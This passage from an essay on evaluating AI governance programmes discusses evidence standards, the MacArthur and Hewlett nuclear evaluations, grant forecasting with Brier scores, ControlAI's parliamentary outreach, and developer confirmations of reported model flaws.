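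Organisers could also test the quality of advice by giving former fellows and other officials the same invented emergency, such as a stolen AI model, and asking experts to judge their plans without knowing who wrote them. Real incidents are better tests. After one like the July 2026 break-ins, an evaluator could ask whom the officials telephoned, how quickly they got an answer, and whether the advice proved correct. If officials never call, or the fellows do no better than other people, the case for the programme becomes much weaker.

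### A standard that rises with the stakes

Karnofsky wrote in 2011 that "the more action is asked of me, the more evidence I require". For governance programmes, the standard should rise with cost, with how far the programme coerces people, and with how hard it would be to reverse. Let B be the benefit if a programme works, C its cost, and H any further harm if it doesn't work. Starting the programme is worthwhile on average if the chance that it works is greater than:

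(C + H) / (B + H)

The table uses invented figures, with a benefit of 100 units in every case.

| Programme | C | H | Chance of success needed | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small research grant | 1 | 0 | 1% | A clear theory of change and a description of what failure would look like |
| Duty to report incidents | 5 | 5 | 10% | A decision the reports could change, and a trial with a few companies |
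| Licences for large AI models, ending after two years | 20 | 15 | 30% | Signs that similar licences changed conduct, and an independent estimate of the costs |
| Permanent licences for large AI models | 20 | 60 | 50% | Several independent kinds of evidence, including results from a temporary version |

The two licensing laws differ only in the harm they would do if they failed. A temporary law needs less evidence because a mistake would end sooner and so do less harm.

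The formula doesn't reflect that a foundation risks its own money, while a law makes other people pay. A donor may reasonably trust a specialist's judgement without being able to explain it fully, and Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy didn't expect to justify all its grants in writing. But a government that can fine a company or close it down owes that company, and the public, evidence they can check.

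The prospect of irreversible harm from AI should lower the standard of evidence for programmes meant to prevent it. If the benefit were 1,000 units instead of 100, the permanent licences would need only about an 8% chance of success. But the licences must have that chance of preventing the catastrophe, and showing that a catastrophe is possible doesn't establish this. The figure of 1,000 would also be a rough estimate that needs a large discount.

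Opponents of a programme should meet the same standard. If a company says that a duty to report incidents would cripple its research, it should provide evidence, such as the hours its staff already spend recording incidents. A government that can't settle the question could try the duty for a year with a few large developers. It should write the end date into the law and require a new vote to extend the duty, because officials and companies that have adapted to a rule will often want to keep it whether or not it works.

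## What evidence to require from a running programme

Once a programme has run for a few years, its funders can compare what happened with what its founders expected. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, hired outside evaluators to do this for its Nuclear Challenges strategy and published the results. The strategy's grantees, like most AI governance groups, were private organisations trying to influence decisions that only governments could make.

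### A nuclear security programme tested against its own aims

The strategy aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials used in nuclear weapons, and to eliminate existing stockpiles. Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020), in *Nuclear Challenges*, report that the Foundation made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020. They worked for ORS Impact, the consultancy that had evaluated the strategy since 2017.

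Under the theory of change, grantees would write policy proposals, bring together officials from countries that distrusted each other, and strengthen the organisations working in the field. Officials would then understand the dangers better and keep talking. By 2025 this would help stabilise the treaties, rules and habits that restrain nuclear weapons. By 2030 governments would be able to negotiate an agreement to end production and eliminate stockpiles. Because the Foundation had set dates, evaluators could say partway through whether the strategy was on course.

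Between May 2019 and June 2020, Gienapp and colleagues interviewed grantees, officials and other experts, surveyed grantees and funders, and studied what members of Congress said and did about nuclear issues, then checked these sources against each other. They acknowledge that it was hard to isolate the effect of any particular set of grants, so their evidence mostly supports claims that the grants contributed to an outcome, not that the outcome can be attributed to them.

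The evaluators found that grantees had made useful contributions. Grantees' proposals had reached senior staff in Congress and the administration, and their meetings had helped to keep governments talking. The evaluators also give four examples of contributions to national policy, including the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina and American funding for research into running submarines on uranium unsuitable for weapons.

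However, the evaluators saw no clear path to the strategy's goal. The system of nuclear agreements was considerably weaker in 2020 than when the strategy began, and the United States had withdrawn from three of them. Formal negotiations had not begun on a proposed treaty to stop the production of weapons material. Gienapp and colleagues concluded that the system was unlikely to be stable by 2025 unless the political situation improved and the Foundation revised both its theory of change and its grants.

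The first steps in the theory of change had worked, but there was little sign that better-informed officials would lead to a stable system. The evaluators suggest several possible reasons, including hostile politics, gaps in their own data and flaws in the theory. A funder needs to know which reason is right, because the same grants might succeed under another president if politics were to blame, but a flawed theory would need replacing. The Foundation had increased its spending in 2017 in response to President Trump's election, but had not significantly changed its methods or the outcomes it expected.

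Gienapp and colleagues call much of the progress "palliative", meaning that it slowed a decline. That claim depends on what would have happened without the grants, and the evaluators were appropriately careful about it. They note that the number of nuclear-armed countries had not risen, but say it is hard to connect this with the grants.

The MacArthur Foundation was less careful than the evaluators when it summarised their work. *Nuclear Challenges*, a page on its website, says the evaluation found "a significant impact towards reducing the risk posed by nuclear weapons". The evaluators had found only progress on short-term outcomes and a few national policies, though the page also reports that the strategy had no clear path to its goal.

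#### The decision to stop

The MacArthur Foundation decided to end its nuclear grantmaking at the end of 2020, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. It announced the decision in February 2021, along with about $30 million of closing grants. Writing for the Foundation in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater explain that they saw no way to achieve the strategy's ambitious goals in time.

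The MacArthur Foundation says the evaluation was only one of several things the board considered, and warns that the evaluators did not assess the wider nuclear field or grantees' work in general. It calls any broader application of the findings "a misuse of this report". This is right, because a strategy can be far from a global agreement while one of its grantees does excellent work on storing plutonium safely. Nor does the evaluation prove that nuclear advocacy doesn't work, since the evaluators never tested that claim.

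In the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the head of one grantee asks why the Foundation didn't change its goals and keep funding the work that was succeeding. The Association had an obvious interest, since the Foundation supplied $400,000 of its $1.6 million annual budget, but the question is a good one. To justify leaving a field, a board needs evidence that its strategy will miss its goal and a comparison of the smaller successes with what the same money could achieve elsewhere. The evaluators had not been hired to make that comparison. But a funder that lowers its goals whenever it is about to miss them will never find that a programme has failed.

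#### The closing grants

The evaluators of the closing grants interviewed 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. Their report, the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), rates progress towards four aims. It found good progress on supporting the field's core organisations, mixed progress on bringing in new people, and some progress on both challenging the theory of nuclear deterrence and the security risks of expanding nuclear power.

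These ratings look better than the 2020 finding, but the aims were easier. Chang and colleagues say that the closing grants focused less on policy outcomes and more on the field itself. The "good" rating is based partly on nearly half of ten core organisations finding some funding to replace that of their largest funder, which was leaving. Most of them still worried about how they would carry on. The evaluators also counted 63 policies and practices on diversity and inclusion among one group of grantees, but 30 of these had begun before the closing grants. A programme that switches from trying to change treaties to strengthening organisations can easily get better ratings without gaining influence on governments.

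### Hewlett's hundred targets

ORS Impact had earlier evaluated a smaller nuclear programme at another American charity, the Hewlett Foundation. According to the evaluation, *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), Hewlett made 128 grants worth $24.7 million over seven years and set more than 100 policy targets. Hewlett's staff reviewed the grants and judged that over 80% had met their targets.

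The evaluators doubted whether grantees' reports were candid, because a grantee that admitted failure could lose its funding. Suppose half the grantees met their targets, and 60% of the rest also reported success. A foundation that believed the reports would count 80% of its grantees as successful.

ORS Impact also criticises the targets for obscuring progress. Grantees at first described work on US-China relations as stalled. When interviewers asked further, they learned that the two countries had moved towards a common language for discussing nuclear security. This may have been a real achievement, but an evaluator who looks for hidden successes afterwards will nearly always find some. Naming such intermediate steps in advance would be better, because evaluators could then also count the steps a programme failed to achieve.

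Asking people in the field who deserved credit would have misled the evaluators in the other direction. Many interviewees didn't know that Hewlett's grants had allowed the Ploughshares Fund to coordinate the campaign for New START, the 2010 arms treaty between the United States and Russia. Hewlett had deliberately kept a low profile. A programme that does little to publicise its work can therefore look less influential than it is.

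### Forecasts agreed before the money moves

In 2026 Jack Lewars, whose firm advises major donors, argued that people who fund AI governance seldom find out whether their grants worked. They estimate a grant's value before they pay and rarely check the estimate afterwards. He proposed a simple routine:

1. Before sending any money, the donor and the grantee agree in writing on a handful of indicators.
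2. The grantee gives each indicator a probability of success.
3. They score the indicators once a year.
4. They leave the failures in.

Lewars describes a project that reported making 20 policy recommendations. When he asked what had happened to them, the grantee said that governments had implemented only 20% of them, even in part. The recommendations were an output, and the four that governments at least partly adopted were closer to an outcome. We can't tell whether four was a good result, because the grantee had made no forecast. If it had given each recommendation a 10% chance, four would be encouraging, since we would expect two successes, but at 50% each, four would be well short of the expected ten. Even with a forecast, an evaluator would have to find out whether governments adopted the four because of the project.

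His firm has used the method with a climate advocacy group in the United States to forecast outcomes, as opposed to activities such as holding 50 meetings. The group gave itself a 60% chance of protecting a tax credit for geothermal and nuclear energy, and a 25% chance of protecting some of the Energy Department's funding. It gave a bill on measuring industrial emissions a 20% chance of passing the House.

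A fundraiser who promises five impressive victories may become more modest when the staff who do the work have to estimate the probability of each. If a grantee gives every target a 95% chance, the donor can ask whether the targets are too easy or too trivial. Lewars would keep funding difficult work that had failed if the grantee had been honest about the odds, which suits a field where, as Teles and Schmitt say, most efforts fail.

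#### Objections

One objection is that reporting takes time. Lewars thinks a grantee can set up and score a plan in about half a day. Someone who had worked inside an organisation replied that it usually takes longer even for one funder, and is extremely time-consuming when several funders each negotiate their own indicators. Lewars agreed that funders should share indicators, and said that reporting on the climate group's plan would take less than ten minutes. That estimate is plausible for recording whether a bill passed, but finding out why it passed takes far longer. A funder that wants to know why should pay for the work, and request it only for the few grants where the answer could change a decision.

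Another objection is that some evidence must stay confidential. An official who copied a campaign's draft may not want the minister's opponents to know, and a company may share a security flaw only on condition that nobody publishes it. In such cases, the grantee could show the evidence to an evaluator whom both sides trust. The evaluator would then publish how many claims of influence the grantee had made and how many the recipients had confirmed. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator, but this is better than relying on the grantee alone.

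Claiming credit in public can also damage the relationships that advocates depend on. Politicians like to think they made up their own minds, and allies may resent a group that takes credit for joint work. Funders therefore shouldn't make grantees advertise their influence. Lewars suggests calling congressional staff to ask how much an advocacy project mattered, which can be surprisingly informative. Staff may overstate the role of a group they like out of politeness, so the caller should also ask who else influenced the decision and what would have happened without the project.

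Fixed targets can also become obsolete. Hewlett kept a target for American approval of a nuclear test ban after some people in the field thought the political opportunity had passed. A grantee should be free to drop such a target if it explains why, but the original forecast should stay in the record so that the grantee cannot hide a likely failure by dropping the target.

### Scoring the forecasts

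The usual way to score probability forecasts is the Brier score. If a grantee makes N forecasts, p is the probability it gave to each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (p − o)²

Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. The table shows five forecasts for the coming year by the Larkfield Institute, an invented organisation that tests AI models, alongside forecasts of the same events by an outsider who knows the field.

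| Event | Larkfield | Outsider | Happened? | Larkfield's squared error | Outsider's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry asks for a briefing | 90% | 70% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| A developer repairs a flaw that Larkfield reports | 60% | 30% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| A developer adopts Larkfield's test for all new models | 50% | 30% | No | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| A bill includes Larkfield's draft text | 30% | 20% | No | 0.09 | 0.04 |
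| The bill becomes law with that text | 20% | 10% | No | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Larkfield did slightly better, but only because of the repair. Without that row, the outsider would win by 0.06 to 0.10. Five forecasts are far too few to show who is the better judge, so a funder should combine several years of them.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If Larkfield really believes that an event has probability p but states r, the score it should expect is:

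p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The last term is zero only when r equals p, so Larkfield gets its best (lowest) expected score by stating what it believes. If it thinks a law has a 20% chance and claims 60% to impress a donor, its expected score doubles from 0.16 to 0.32. Scoring will restrain a grantee only if donors check past scores before making the next grant.

A grantee can get a low score without achieving much. Larkfield could give ten ambitious goals a 1% chance each, make no effort and get an almost perfect score. It could also forecast only things that are nearly certain to happen. Donors therefore also need to look at how important the targets were and how many were met. Comparing the grantee's score with an outsider's on the same events helps too, because neither can gain an advantage by choosing easier questions.

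#### Forecasts with and without the grant

An accurate forecast that a law will pass is not evidence that the grantee caused it to pass. Animal Ask's *The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying* separates a policy's success rate into the chance it would have had without lobbying and the amount that lobbying adds. Academic research has mostly measured the two together, and Animal Ask concludes that there isn't enough evidence to estimate how much lobbying adds.

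Donors can try to get around this by asking for one forecast with the grant and another without it. In *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, FutureSearch, which sells automated forecasts, describes doing this for 18 AI safety proposals in the summer of 2026. One was from the GPAI Policy Lab, which is working on ways to prove how a developer trained a model. FutureSearch estimated that the lab had an 11% chance of persuading a recognised outside body to use or cite its work by the end of 2028 without a grant, and a 27% chance with a grant of $2.47 million.

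Comparing forecasts with and without the grant is useful, but the forecasts are uncertain. When FutureSearch gave the same question to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, Claude put the chance without the grant at 28%. That differed from FutureSearch's own estimate by as much as FutureSearch expected the grant to add. A donor can also check only one forecast in each pair against the outcome, because it either makes the grant or doesn't. A donor with many proposals of similar quality could choose among them by lottery and compare the results of those it funded with the rest.

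### What lawmakers' signatures show

ControlAI campaigns for governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its staff brief lawmakers individually and ask them to take a public position. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea writes that in little more than a year the group briefed over 200 parliamentarians and built a coalition of more than 110 British lawmakers. Andrea also credits the group's work with leading to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

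*The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*, an essay written from inside the campaign, uses figures like these to criticise other AI safety groups. It says policy experts warned ControlAI that it could not raise extinction or binding regulation with politicians, and argues that the support of 112 British lawmakers proved the experts wrong. It also argues that many organisations avoided these subjects out of misplaced caution.

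A critic replied that neither the briefings nor the signatures of 35 members of the House of Commons showed that the campaign was effective. He said the House of Lords has little power and debates five to ten subjects every working day. He would have been more impressed if many of the lawmakers had made the risk of an AI takeover one of their main issues. He also saw no evidence that ControlAI's approach worked better than more gradual steps, such as winning support for the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

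A defender answered that the essay made a narrower claim, that many lawmakers had engaged with the subject although experts had said they would not. The signatures are good evidence for this if the experts said what the essay attributes to them, because a politician who signs a public statement about human extinction has at least heard the argument and is willing to be associated with it.

The critic is right about the larger claim. Signing commits a lawmaker to less than proposing an amendment or voting against their party does, and the lawmakers who agree to sign may be the ones who were already worried. The Lords debates are better evidence, because somebody had to use parliamentary time for them. To credit ControlAI with the debates, an evaluator would need to know who asked for them, when that person first had contact with the campaign, and whether they had raised the subject before.

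*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the campaign with three others, including Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, on how quickly each recruited supporters and with how many staff. ControlAI had none of six starting advantages, such as founders with inside connections or celebrity supporters, while every other campaign had at least one. The paper also counts more than 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry during the same period. These comparisons make the recruitment look impressive, but a campaign can recruit politicians efficiently without changing what they do.

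The number of supporters is also uncertain. FutureSearch reports that ControlAI claimed more than 125 supporters in the British Parliament and more than 30 in Canada's. FutureSearch's own estimate was 120 to 130 in total, counting only sitting members named in the campaign's public statements. The difference may come from supporters who have retired or haven't been listed, but a funder should agree on the definition of a supporter before counting. FutureSearch also mentions, without naming it, an evaluation of the campaign that begins with a disclosure of overlap between its authors and ControlAI's staff. Anyone relying on a favourable study should check for such links first.

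ControlAI could get better evidence with little extra work. Suppose 200 lawmakers have agreed to meet its staff, who can see only half of them in the next six months. The campaign could choose at random which 100 to meet first and, before meeting the rest, count how many in each group have asked a parliamentary question about superintelligence. If 12 in the first group have asked one and only 4 in the second, the briefings probably caused some of the difference. This would be much better evidence than a list of signatures, though it would not show that the questions changed any law.

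### When a developer confirms a repair

Evidence is usually stronger when it comes from the organisation that changed its behaviour. FutureSearch gives the example of Transluce, a nonprofit that makes tools for examining AI models. In its published safety report for Claude 4, Anthropic mentioned using one of these tools, Docent. This is better evidence than Transluce's own statement that many people use Docent. But FutureSearch found no mention of Transluce's tools in later reports on the main models from Anthropic or OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute has also released a similar free tool, so Anthropic might have had an alternative if Docent had never existed.

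A developer's confirmation that it fixed a flaw reported by the UK AI Security Institute is better evidence still. It suggests that the report reached the right people, that they took it seriously and that the company changed its system. The confirmation is also somewhat more credible because it is slightly awkward for a company to admit that outsiders found something its own staff had missed. A lawmaker's signature doesn't show that anyone with control over an AI system did anything.

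The developer's confirmation is limited evidence, because the developer may benefit from appearing cooperative and its own testers might have found the same flaw a week later. The dates of the institute's report and of the repair would help, as would the developer's list of flaws it already knew about. Testers should also try new versions of the attack. Suppose the attack worked in 20 of 50 trials before the repair. If the original version never works afterwards but new versions work in 15 of 50, the developer has blocked one attack without removing much of the weakness.

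Some of these details must stay secret until the flaw is repaired, because publishing them would help attackers. The institute could still publish how many serious flaws it reported, how many the developers repaired and how many repairs passed a second test. These figures would show a change in how particular companies act, but not in the direction of AI.

### The minimum evidence for each link

A programme needs evidence for all the steps it claims, and only those. A group that says only that it briefed lawmakers can prove this with a list of meetings. If it says that it made AI safer, it needs evidence for all six steps from its own work to the trajectory of AI. Later steps should have more independent checks, because claims about them flatter the programme and its funder more.

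| Link | Minimum evidence | Common false substitute | Who should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | The finished report, test or law, with its date and cost | A launch announcement or a plan | The funder |
| Receipt | Confirmation that someone with the power to decide had it before the decision | Downloads, press coverage or a sent email | The funder, by asking the recipient's office |
| Use | Minutes, drafts or questions showing what the recipient did with it | A letter of thanks or a passing citation | An evaluator who can interview recipients in confidence |
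| Decision | Dated records showing that the decision changed because of the work, after a search for other explanations | A decision that happens to match the programme's advice | An evaluator with no stake in the programme's success |
| Conduct | The developer's confirmation, plus a repeat test or inspection some months later | A signed pledge or a new written policy | A regulator, or testers whom the developer doesn't choose |
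| Trajectory | A lasting change across several leading developers, compared with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise | One delayed product or one safer model | Several independent research groups that publish their data and methods |
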